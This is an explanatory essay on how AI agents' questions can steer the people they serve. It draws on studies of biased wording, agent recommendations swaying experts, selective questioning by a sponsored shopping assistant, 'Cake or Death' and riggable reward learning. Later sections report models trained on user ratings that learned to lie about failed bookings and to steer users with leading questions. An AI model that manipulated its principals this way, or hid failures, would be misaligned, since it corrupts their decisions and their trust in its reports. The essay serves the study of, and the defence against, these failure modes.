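Wording that influences replies isn't always harmful. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) set out to influence replies deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a program learns what people value from their choices between pairs of examples. The program needs a response model, which the paper calls a preference model. If people choose on a different basis from the one the program assumes, it learns the wrong values.

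Suppose one person buys a lottery ticket and wins, and another keeps their money. Someone asked which of them did better could pick the winner, judging by what happened, or the person who didn't buy a ticket, judging by the quality of the decision. Researchers call the first basis partial return, the sum of the rewards in the part of the story people see, and the second regret, the amount by which each decision fell short of the best one available. People with the same values can give different answers depending on which basis they use.

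Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a simple driving game in which a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. They taught participants these scores first, so everyone had the same goal. Participants then compared pairs of routes. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer?" They asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to get answers based on partial return, and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to get answers based on regret.

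The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but the change could have been due to chance. In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so the quality of a decision could differ from the quality of its result. Neither new question had a significant effect in the intended direction. One of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move choices towards a third model, based on how much a route improved the vehicle's prospects, but it moved them significantly towards regret.

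The experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group, so they could easily have missed real effects, and a single significant result in an unexpected direction is weak evidence. Stronger methods, such as showing people the regret or partial return of each route or training them to calculate it, clearly changed their choices in the same game. Training people in regret did not carry over to a different game, possibly because the training tired them out.

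The programs usually learned better from the replies to the reworded questions, even where the change in people's choices was too small to be significant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore see such influence as useful. They want to change how people express their values, but not the values themselves, so that a program interprets the replies correctly. The question "Which do you prefer?" leaves each person to decide what to base the answer on.

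The argument also applies to the folder. The same principal could answer "delete" to "Which would tidy things up best?" and "archive" to "Which would you be least likely to regret?" Both answers are honest, and the agent can use either if its response model fits the question it asked. It makes a mistake if it asks the first question and interprets the reply as an answer to the second. Whether the influence is harmless therefore depends on who chose the wording and why. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues picked questions that would make replies easier to interpret, but an agent that benefits from deletion could pick the first question because it makes "delete" a more likely answer.

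### When the agent has a favourite

Agents often say which option they would choose. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much this affects experts. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the work and gives advice while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

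Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, worked with Claude Code on a realistic task. A fictional farming cooperative had offered its members a paid advice service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to everyone or close it. The analysts had to make four decisions about method before they made a recommendation. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the analysts didn't know that a virtual coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

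According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent was told to treat its favoured option as its own view, bring it up when the analysis reached that point, and defend it with the strongest argument the data supported. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against that option.

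The table combines the follow rates in that report with the options that Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Change over time, or differences in level after statistical adjustment | 82% |
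| Which farms to count | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

On average, analysts agreed with the agent 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip decided which option the agent recommended. The coin flip is a major strength of the design, since if the agent had recommended its own favourites, analysts might have agreed simply because it was right.

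We can also work out how many decisions the agent changed. Suppose that in a fraction $s$ of decisions the analyst takes whatever the agent favours, and in the rest makes their own choice. They will match the agent in all of the first group and half of the second:

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = 0.86$$

which gives $s = 0.72$. Herdagdelen and colleagues get the same figure by comparing how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points.

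Many of these analysts may have had no firm view until the agent raised the matter, but in 38 cases the analyst had already stated a preference. In those cases, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. Thirty-eight cases are too few for precise percentages, but the gap is too big to put down to chance. 凤凰网 reports that one analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for a different approach to two of the decisions, the analyst told it to use its own recommendation.

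When analysts later explained each of their choices without access to the conversation, they seldom gave the agent credit. In these explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent every time were about as confident in their conclusions as those who resisted at least once.

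Experts have failed to notice such influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgement. An AI agent therefore can't reliably check for influence by asking "Did my suggestion affect your answer?"

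### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly chosen favourite for the final recommendation, but its influence there was much weaker. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured closing it. The main analysis estimated an overall effect of 17 percentage points, with $p = 0.069$, so if the agent had no influence, a result at least this strong in the expected direction would still occur about 7% of the time. TecnoAndroid notes that a simpler analysis, without adjustment for differences between the analysts, gave $p = 0.037$, and that both analyses tested for an effect in only one direction. The evidence for a direct effect is therefore suggestive at best.

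By that stage the analysts had less room for judgement. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by 3% to 4%, so the recommendation was fairly obvious when an analyst's estimate was well above or below that range. The choice of method could move the estimate by several percentage points, so the agent had already influenced the outcome through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted from the agent's coin flips alone whether analysts would recommend extending or closing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

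An agent that asks its principal about details first and the main decision last could have the same kind of influence. Suppose it recommends counting files as "unused" after 30 days instead of a year, and the principal agrees. When the agent later asks "Shall I delete the unused files?", it has already largely chosen which files the question covers.

The 86% figure comes from a trial of an agent that argued for its preferences, which the researchers had deliberately made strong so that they could measure the effect. An ordinary agent may have a milder preference or none. The trial also covered only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. TecnoAndroid reasonably points out that accepting a convincing argument isn't the same as giving up your own judgement.

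That defence works for choices of method, where the agent may know as much as the analyst, but less well when the agent is trying to find out what someone wants. If a principal wants files deleted because the agent has just argued for deletion, the agent learns little from the reply about what the principal wanted beforehand.

### How coding agents put their questions

In the trial, the agent made its case in conversation, but many questions from coding agents are shorter and come as a menu. According to Anthropic's developer guide, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Claude writes both the questions and the options. An app shows an "Other" choice, which lets the user type an answer, only if the developer adds one. When options differ visually, as two page layouts do, they can include previews.

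This format lets a principal answer in seconds, saves the agent from having to interpret a rambling reply, and shows people possibilities they might not have thought of. But Schuman and Scott's experiment suggests that principals will rarely use "Other", even when what they want isn't on the list. If Claude offers "delete" and "archive" for the old folder, a principal who wants the files moved to a colleague's drive will probably pick "archive".

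Some tools also label the option they recommend. OpenAI has instructed the model in its coding agent Codex to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label. People already tend to favour the earlier options in a written list. A recommended option is also similar to a default, the option that applies unless someone changes it. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), by Jachimowicz and colleagues, combined 58 studies and found that defaults have a considerable effect on average. The effect was larger when people took the default as a sign of what its designer thought they should do, and "(Recommended)" is an explicit sign of this.

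There is little direct evidence on how much the label changes answers to a coding agent. For the folder example, suppose principals take the recommended option as often as the analysts in the trial followed the agent, so 72% choose whatever the agent recommends, and the other 28% answer correctly. The table shows what the answer is worth to an agent that knows this, before subtracting the 1 point the agent loses by asking.

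| How the agent asks | Principals who choose "delete" | Belief in deletion after "delete" | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, every reply correct | 80% | 1 | 8 |
| "Delete (Recommended)" | 94% | 0.85 | 0 |
| "Archive (Recommended)" | 22% | 1 | 2.2 |

How much a recommendation damages the answer depends on which option the agent recommends. If it recommends deletion, nearly everyone chooses deletion, so the agent learns almost nothing from that answer. Its belief that the principal wants the files deleted rises only from 0.8 to 0.85, below the 0.9 it needs before deleting. An agent that took the answer at face value would delete anyway and lose 5 points on average. If the agent recommends archiving, most principals who want the files deleted won't say so, but those who do choose deletion must want it.

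A label without an argument probably sways fewer people than the agent in the trial did. If 30% followed the label, an answer to "Delete (Recommended)" would be worth 2.6 points, the same as an answer from principals who wrongly approve 30% of unwanted deletions. At 39%, asking would no longer be worthwhile.

Recommendations do have a proper use. An agent asking which database to use for a new project may know much more about databases than the principal, who may be glad to follow its advice. The agent should then treat the principal's agreement as permission to act on its own judgement, not as independent confirmation of it.

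### Fair wording, honest replies and the wrong question

An agent that words its questions neutrally, recommends nothing and gets honest answers can still steer the outcome by asking only about matters on which an honest answer favours a particular result. This is called selective questioning. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) studies it with a simulated shopping assistant whose platform benefits if the customer buys a particular product.

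One of Li's examples involves two pairs of headphones, with scores out of 10. Li does not name the first quality, so we'll call it "sound".

| | Price | Sound | Comfort | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones A | 103 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Headphones B | 114 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

The first user cares mostly about sound, with weights of 0.68 for sound, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. The second cares mostly about comfort, so the weights for sound and comfort are swapped. To calculate how good a product is for a user, we multiply each score by its weight, add the results and divide by 10. If the product is the more expensive one, we then subtract the price difference divided by 400, which is 0.0275 for B.

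| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| User who cares about sound | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| User who cares about comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |

So the first user should buy A and the second should buy B. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both users truthfully reply that comfort does. For the first user, comfort is a minor concern, but it still matters more than battery life. The recommender, a separate program that is given the products, the question and the reply, chooses B for both.

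If the recommender starts by treating every set of weights as equally likely, the average weight on each quality is one third. A is then worth 0.633 and B 0.639, almost a tie. After the reply, the average weight on comfort rises to one half and the average weight on battery life falls to one sixth, while sound stays at one third. A is now worth 0.600 and B 0.706, so B looks clearly better.

If the platform wants to sell A, the assistant can ask whether sound or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully reply that sound does, and by the same arithmetic A is worth 0.683 and B 0.606. Both users now get A, although the users, the products and the recommender are unchanged.

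The recommender's response model wrongly assumed that "battery life" was as likely a reply as "comfort", so the recommender treated "comfort" as evidence about the user. If the only users are the two in the example, everyone says "comfort", so Bayes' rule leaves the recommender's belief unchanged and the question has no value. With equal numbers of the two users, B is the better product to recommend to everyone, with an average value of 0.66. Asking "Does sound or comfort matter more?" would let the recommender give each user the right product and raise the average to 0.78.

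A real customer might say "comfort, but what I really care about is the sound", whereas Li's simulated users can only answer the comparison the assistant gives them. A multiple-choice menu encourages people to do the same.

### The stress test

Li tested this with simulated purchases of chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. The 40 cases came from 20 combinations of products and user needs, with each of the two products sponsored once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question per case under three instructions. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful difference between the products. The mild commercial instruction added that the platform would benefit if the user chose the sponsored product, but told the model to remain helpful. The targeted instruction was to compare the sponsored product's greatest strength with a quality both products shared equally, and to leave out the rival's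 greatest strength.

With the mild instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time, the same as with neutral questions. The model still asked about both qualities that mattered in 39 of the 40 cases. With the targeted instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product 70% of the time.

The sponsored product was the best one for the user in 16 of the 40 cases, and the recommender chose it in all 16 whichever question the assistant asked. In 12 of the other 24 cases, the targeted question led the recommender to choose the sponsored product, which left those users worse off. No user ended up better off. The average loss over all 40 cases was 0.055 on the same scale as the headphone values.

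Using a different recommender didn't help. A second language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, made the same choice as the first on all 120 questions and answers, and a simple Bayesian program also chose the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often. Li concludes that the problem comes from how the question presents the choice, not from a reasoning fault peculiar to language models. Each recommender's conclusion was sensible given its evidence, but none had the information that someone had selected that evidence to favour one product.

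This makes selective questioning hard to spot from the final recommendation. Li used another model to judge 20 of the targeted conversations. It rated the recommendation as consistent with the user's answer in all 20, including five in which the user got a noticeably worse product. But when it had to judge whether the question covered the main difference between the products, it marked that difference as missing in all 20.

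The users in this test are synthetic, and Li invented their needs and the scale that measures their losses. In every product category, each product has one strength of its own and all the products share one quality. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much selective questioning would affect real shoppers. They also don't show that assistants do this without being told to, since the only harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to leave something out. The mild instruction had no effect, which is somewhat reassuring, but that result covers only one model, one prompt and one question per purchase.

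Even without a sponsor, an agent may ask one-sided questions because it asks about whatever is easiest to put into words. Suppose the old project folder contains bulky drafts and a few signed contracts, and the agent asks, "Do you need the disk space more than the old drafts?" Principals who want everything deleted say yes, but so do those who want to keep the folder for the contracts, because they don't need the drafts either.

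If all principals would say yes, the reply is no evidence for or against deleting the folder. But an agent that assumes only half of those who want the folder kept would say yes doubles its odds that the principal wants it deleted. A second question of the same kind, such as "Is the project finished?", doubles them again to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The agent then deletes the folder and loses 10 points on average, even though both questions were fairly worded and both answers were honest.

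## When an agent gains by getting a particular answer

An agent's incentive to steer replies through its wording depends on what it is rewarded for and how it interprets the replies. To isolate that incentive, assume that no question changes the principal's intent. Whether the principal wants the old folder deleted or kept, they still want the same thing after answering.

### One leading question and three agents

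Suppose the agent can choose between two questions. The neutral one, "Do you want the files deleted?", gets a wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever outcome the principal wants. The leading one is "This folder is only taking up space, so I'll delete it, all right?" Principals who want the files deleted say yes to it 99% of the time, and those who want them kept say yes 60% of the time. These rates are invented, but in some of the experiments described earlier, changing the wording shifted answers by as much.

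An agent that serves the principal's real intent, and knows these rates, gains nothing from the leading question. It would hear yes 91.2% of the time, but a yes would raise its belief in deletion from 0.8 to only 0.87, and it needs 0.9. If it deleted after every yes, it would score

$$0.8 \times 0.99 \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.60 \times 90 = 7.92 - 10.80 = -2.88$$

The agent would therefore archive no matter what the principal said, which makes the question worthless. It asks the neutral question instead, because that one is still worth 5.4 points.

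A second agent earns 10 points for every deletion that the principal approves and nothing otherwise. A developer might well choose this measure because approvals are easy to count. The neutral question gets a yes 74% of the time, so it earns this agent 7.4 points on average, while the leading question earns it 9.12. If the agent switches to the leading question, it gains 1.72 points and the principal loses 8.28.

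A third agent, like the trusting agent in the earlier yes-bias example, tries to serve the principal but takes every reply as true. It expects 8 points from either wording, so it has no motive to mislead. It also has no reason to avoid the leading question, and might choose it because it sounds friendlier.

| Agent | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the real intent and models replies correctly | 5.4 | 0 |
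| Earns 10 points per approved deletion | 7.4 | 9.12 |
| Takes replies as true: what it expects | 8 | 8 |
| Takes replies as true: what the principal gets | 5.4 | −2.88 |

The first agent doesn't always prefer neutral wording, though. Suppose wrongly deleting the files would lose 900 points instead of 90, which makes the neutral question worthless. The agent could instead ask, "Nobody can recover these files afterwards. Are you certain you want them gone?" If this leads 40% of the principals who want deletion to say no, but only 1% of those who want the files kept say yes, the question is worth $4.8 - 1.8 = 3$ points. It pushes people towards no, and the agent chooses it because a yes then becomes trustworthy. An agent that serves the principal's intent can gain from wording that makes replies more informative, but it gains nothing from a yes in itself.

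### "Cake or Death"

The third agent has no motive to mislead because it is as naive in predicting replies as it is in interpreting them. Suppose it learns from its records that the leading question gets a yes 91% of the time and the neutral one 74%, but it still treats every yes as the truth. It now expects 9.12 points from the leading question and 7.4 from the neutral one, the same as the agent that earns points for approvals. It has acquired a motive to mislead without being rewarded for approvals, because it predicts replies better but still interprets them naively.

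Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a more general version of this argument, called "Cake or Death", in 2015. An AI is unsure whether people value cake or death. If it asks a dull question, they say "cake", but it can also find a seductive question to which they say "death". An AI that assumes people are rational can't explain both replies with one simple preference, but it can suppose that people value cake in worlds where it asked the dull question and death in worlds where it asked the seductive one. This theory fits everything people have said and correctly predicts what they will say next. If death is easier to provide than cake, the AI does best, by its own estimate, to ask the seductive question and then provide death.

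The same thing can happen with the folder. Suppose a principal wants the files kept and says so when the agent asks neutrally, but says yes to the leading question. An agent that assumes the principal is rational concludes that deletion is worth −90 to them after the neutral question and +10 after the leading one. Archiving is worth 0 in both cases. The agent therefore expects 0 points from asking neutrally and 10 from asking the leading question, so it asks the leading question and deletes the files, and the principal loses 90 points.

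A designer can't easily fix this by telling the AI that preferences don't depend on its questions. A question is an event in the world, and a preference could depend on it as on any other event. Many real preferences do depend on circumstances, such as wanting an umbrella when it rains. To rule out the theory that what a person wants changes with how the AI asks, the AI needs an assumption about which circumstances people care about and which only distort their answers. It can't learn this from their replies, because "she wants deletion if I ask this way" and "this wording misleads her" predict the same replies.

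The argument targets learners that assume people are rational, but allowing for some mistakes isn't enough to avoid the problem. At $\beta = 0.1$, a mistaken yes to deletion is almost impossible under the Boltzmann model, whatever the wording. If 60% of the principals who want the files kept say yes, a learner using that model will also infer that they want deletion. To avoid this, the response model has to include the effect of the wording.

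### Can an agent steer if it doesn't foresee the effect?

One reply to "Cake or Death" is that an agent can only optimise effects it predicts. If it expects every question to leave its belief unchanged on average, it can't expect any series of questions to push that belief towards the answer it prefers. The designer would then only have to keep the agent from predicting how the wording of its questions affects people.

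The reply works for deliberate steering, because the third agent expects 8 points from either question. But the principal still loses 2.88 points on average whenever that agent happens to ask the leading one. The agent's ignorance is also hard to preserve. REVOIR simulates replies with a language model, whose training text includes a great deal about how salespeople get a yes. If a developer makes these simulations more realistic but the agent still interprets replies naively, it again has a motive to mislead. Training can also favour leading questions even if the agent predicts nothing, as the last part of this section explains.

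A better remedy is to use one accurate response model both to predict replies and to interpret them. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* discusses a similar argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah about assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a goal that only the person knows. Shah points out that the goal is fixed from the start, so an assistant that plays optimally must update its beliefs about the goal by Bayes' rule and can't expect to push them in a chosen direction.

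The post answers that a method can look like this and still let the AI influence what it learns. An AI might start with equal probabilities for cake and death and update "according to what the programmer says". The AI can influence what the programmer says, even though this sounds like ordinary learning. In a comment below the post, Shah agrees that a bad starting belief or update rule leads to bad behaviour, and claims only that the cause wouldn't be the assistant rigging its own learning. On both views, the principal's safety depends on whether the response model is right, so the two positions are closer than they first seem.

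The post also describes an AI that has a reason to persuade people even though its beliefs are accurate. The AI knows that an operation would help a patient but may not operate without consent, so it gains by getting the patient to consent. An agent that needs permission to delete a folder is in the same position. If it is 99% sure that the principal wants the files gone, and may delete only after a yes, the neutral question scores

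$$0.99 \times 0.9 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 90 = 8.82$$

and the leading question scores 9.26, because fewer principals block a deletion they want by mistake. With these numbers, the leading question is better whenever the agent is more than 98% sure. So a rule that requires permission, which protects principals from overconfident agents, also gives a confident and well-meaning agent a reason to word its questions to get a yes.

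### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined these concerns formally. They study agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. A goal, or reward function $R$, scores every possible course of events. The agent's policy $\pi$ determines what it does in each situation, and the agent ends up with a history $h$ of everything it did and observed. A learning process gives the probability of each goal after each history, $P(R \mid h)$.

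The process is unriggable if the expected goal,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy, from the start and from every later point. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent's own actions can push the expected result towards a goal it prefers.

Suppose an agent takes the goal to be whatever the principal replies. The goal is then deletion 91.2% of the time with the leading question and 74% of the time with the neutral one. The agent can change how often the goal is deletion by choosing the question, so the process is riggable. If an agent instead applies Bayes' rule with the correct response model, its belief that the goal is deletion averages 0.8 after either question, so its process is unriggable.

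A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. If $\mu$ stands for one possible way the world might be, the condition is that some fixed rule $P(R \mid \mu)$ exists for which

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which world it is in.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent independently gives either answer with equal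 probability, the process is unriggable, because neither choice of parent makes banking more likely. It is still influenceable, because the choice of parent decides the career whenever the parents disagree.

Unriggable processes can therefore still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that swaps the rewards but not the colours. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch anyway, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

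A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse under every goal it considers possible. Suppose the child scores 10 if banking is the goal and 1 if medicine is, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. Asking the mother, who will say "banker", lowers the score by 1 under either goal. The child may still ask her, because her answer makes banking the goal.

| The child asks | Answer | Score if the goal is banking | Score if the goal is medicine | Score under the goal it adopts |
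|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | Banker | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The father | Doctor | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Whichever career is right, the child would score 1 point more by asking the father, but it asks the mother because her answer selects the goal on which it can score 9. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. Not every riggable process leads to one, but they also prove that the goals in any riggable process can be relabelled, with the rest of the process unchanged, so that the best-scoring policy makes such a sacrifice.

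They tested simple learning programs on a grid of 12 squares that held the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. An agent lost 0.1 points with each step, and they counted the mother's answer as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the riggable agent walked over to hear her say it before collecting the money, and scored 9.5. An agent that treated her answer as an established fact went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

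When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the riggable agent asked neither of them. It treated both goals as equally likely until it had an answer, so it took the money and calculated its score as 4.9. Its score under the correct goal was −0.1, while the other agent collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An agent with the same flaw would have a reason to ask its principal a question when it already knows the answer will be yes, and not to ask when it expects a no.

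Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain with an envelope. If an agent has to pursue whatever goal someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write one itself. If it has to pursue the goal that someone *would have written* had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own message is no evidence of what that person would have written. In the folder example, the corresponding rule is "do what the principal would have said to the neutral question", so the agent gets no credit for a yes that the wording of its question produced.

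The rule removes the motive to steer, but principals still answer the neutral question wrongly 10% of the time. Developers would also have to settle the rule in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, but most developers want users to be able to correct an agent partway through a task. Developers would also need to define "asking", or the agent may find something that technically counts as asking and always gets the reply that suits it.

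### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

A causal diagram can help developers find such incentives before they build an agent. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can send only one fixed message, asking for the password, it learns whether each user knows the password but can't affect it. If it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell everyone the password and then let them in. Letting the bot choose its message adds an arrow to the diagram, from the bot's action to whether the user knows the password.

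Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a general form of this test. The diagram has nodes for the system's decisions, for the important variables in its surroundings, and for the score that the system learns to maximise. The system has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its decisions, through that variable, to its score. For the agent that earns points for approvals, the path is short:

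$$\text{wording} \rightarrow \text{reply} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

The agent that serves the principal's real intent also has a path through the reply, because the reply determines whether it deletes the files. By this test alone, any agent that finds questions useful has some incentive to affect the answers. But this agent's score also depends on the principal's intent, so a false yes leads it to delete the files and lose 90 points. The diagram shows where steering the reply could raise an agent's score, but finding out whether it does requires a calculation like the one above.

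An agent with an incentive to steer answers won't necessarily do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never discover a strategy that would benefit it, because it had too little data or training. A system can also manipulate people without any incentive, for example because it learned to write from text that contains manipulation. An agent might therefore ask leading questions just because people often do.

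Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive from hiding it. A developer can remove it by heavily penalising influence over people or by limiting what the system can do to them, as with a forum bot that has one fixed message. To hide the incentive, the developer has the system plan as though its outputs had no effect on the person. The naive third agent works this way, and so does the proposal to keep an agent from predicting the effects of its wording. This removes the motive to influence the person, but the outputs still affect them, so the naive agent can mislead its principal by accident.

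### Why a well-meaning assistant might hide something

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with the right goal can have reasons to interfere with what people see. In their games, the person and the assistant want the same outcome, but each may see only part of the situation. The assistant interferes if it gives the person less information than another action with the same practical effects would have given.

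In one of their examples, an assistant needs to learn the preferences of a user who is choosing between two computers on which to run a job. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little which company made the ordinary processors. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a computer for her. Both computers available today have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which manufacturer she prefers. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics computer, her choice reveals the more important preference. She loses a little today, because she may end up with the processor she likes less, but gains more later.

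The user could have revealed the same thing without any trickery, by using today's choice as a code in which the first computer means "I prefer graphics processors". But she and the assistant haven't agreed on such a code, and using it would sometimes require her to pick the computer she likes less. Emmons and colleagues prove that the reason to interfere disappears if the two can send each other messages freely. Messages only from the assistant to the user aren't enough, because the assistant lacks information that the user has.

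An agent that can ask its principal a direct question therefore has much less need for a disguised one. The paper defends the example by arguing that asking before every decision would be a burden when there are many of them. This makes the example more relevant to clarifying questions than it first appears, because a heavy burden per question would give an agent a reason to get its answers some other way.

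An assistant may also hide options to convey what it knows. In another example, a user is about to install one of ten versions of a program, and the assistant knows which ones are incompatible with the rest of the system. If it can't talk to the user, the best it can do is leave those versions off the list. A coding agent can do the same with the menus it offers. A menu with two options may leave out eight that wouldn't work, or eight that the agent would rather the principal didn't choose, and it looks the same in either case.

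Human error provides one more reason. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only which setting is better. If the user follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the summary leads to an average score of 3.93 and the manual to 3.86, because users who read that the difference is 1 point pick the wrong setting 27% of the time. The gain is small and depends on the Boltzmann model being true, but the example fits the common experience that too much detail can make a choice harder.

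In a simulation with five products, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products lowered the score when the assistant had no knowledge of its own, but that hiding more of them helped as the assistant knew more. When the person chose almost at random, the best strategy was to hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for them. Since an assistant may hide things for good or bad reasons, the researchers suggest that future systems could tell users when they have left something out and let users override the omission.

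### What models learn from user feedback

Those results concern ideal agents that plan perfectly. Language models learn their behaviour in training, which can reward leading questions even if the model never infers why they succeed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and further training.

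In one setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it kept asking the user for more information as though nothing had happened, and sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip with leading questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It learned to ask such questions because a user who no longer wants the flight won't complain that it isn't booked.

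Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter was worse at detecting subtle steering than open lies, so training still rewarded the steering. A developer who screens an agent's questions for false statements could run into the same problem, because a question can be leading without containing a false statement.

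In another test, where users asked for personal advice, the researchers made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't change. An agent that asks leading questions only of the people who respond to them can therefore go unnoticed in average results.

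When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply. Either way, asking an agent why it worded a question as it did is unlikely to expose the problem.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic. The models, which included versions of Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters, are also old now. The researchers point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which had real people judge the answers and found milder effects of the same kind.

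Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how such training strengthens a habit. They study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Standard training raises the probability of each response according to its reward, while holding the model close to its original behaviour. If a fraction $s$ of a model's questions are leading at first, and the average rewards for leading and neutral questions are $r_L$ and $r_N$, their formula implies that the fraction after training, $s'$, satisfies

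$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\; e^{\lambda\,(r_L - r_N)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the training. Suppose 10% of the agent's questions about folders are leading and it earns 10 points per approved deletion, so the rewards are 9.12 and 7.4. At $\lambda = 1$, the share of leading questions rises to 38%, and at $\lambda = 3$ it rises to 95%. If the reward were instead the principal's true score after the agent acts on the reply, −2.88 and 5.4, leading questions would almost disappear.

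The formula does not require the model to predict how people will respond. This is the most serious weakness in the reply to "Cake or Death", because training can do the optimising even when the model predicts nothing. The formula also implies that this kind of training amplifies a habit but does not create it, since a share of zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the folder example, a similar penalty on leading questions would have to be at least 1.72 points, and the developer would need a reliable way to recognise such questions.

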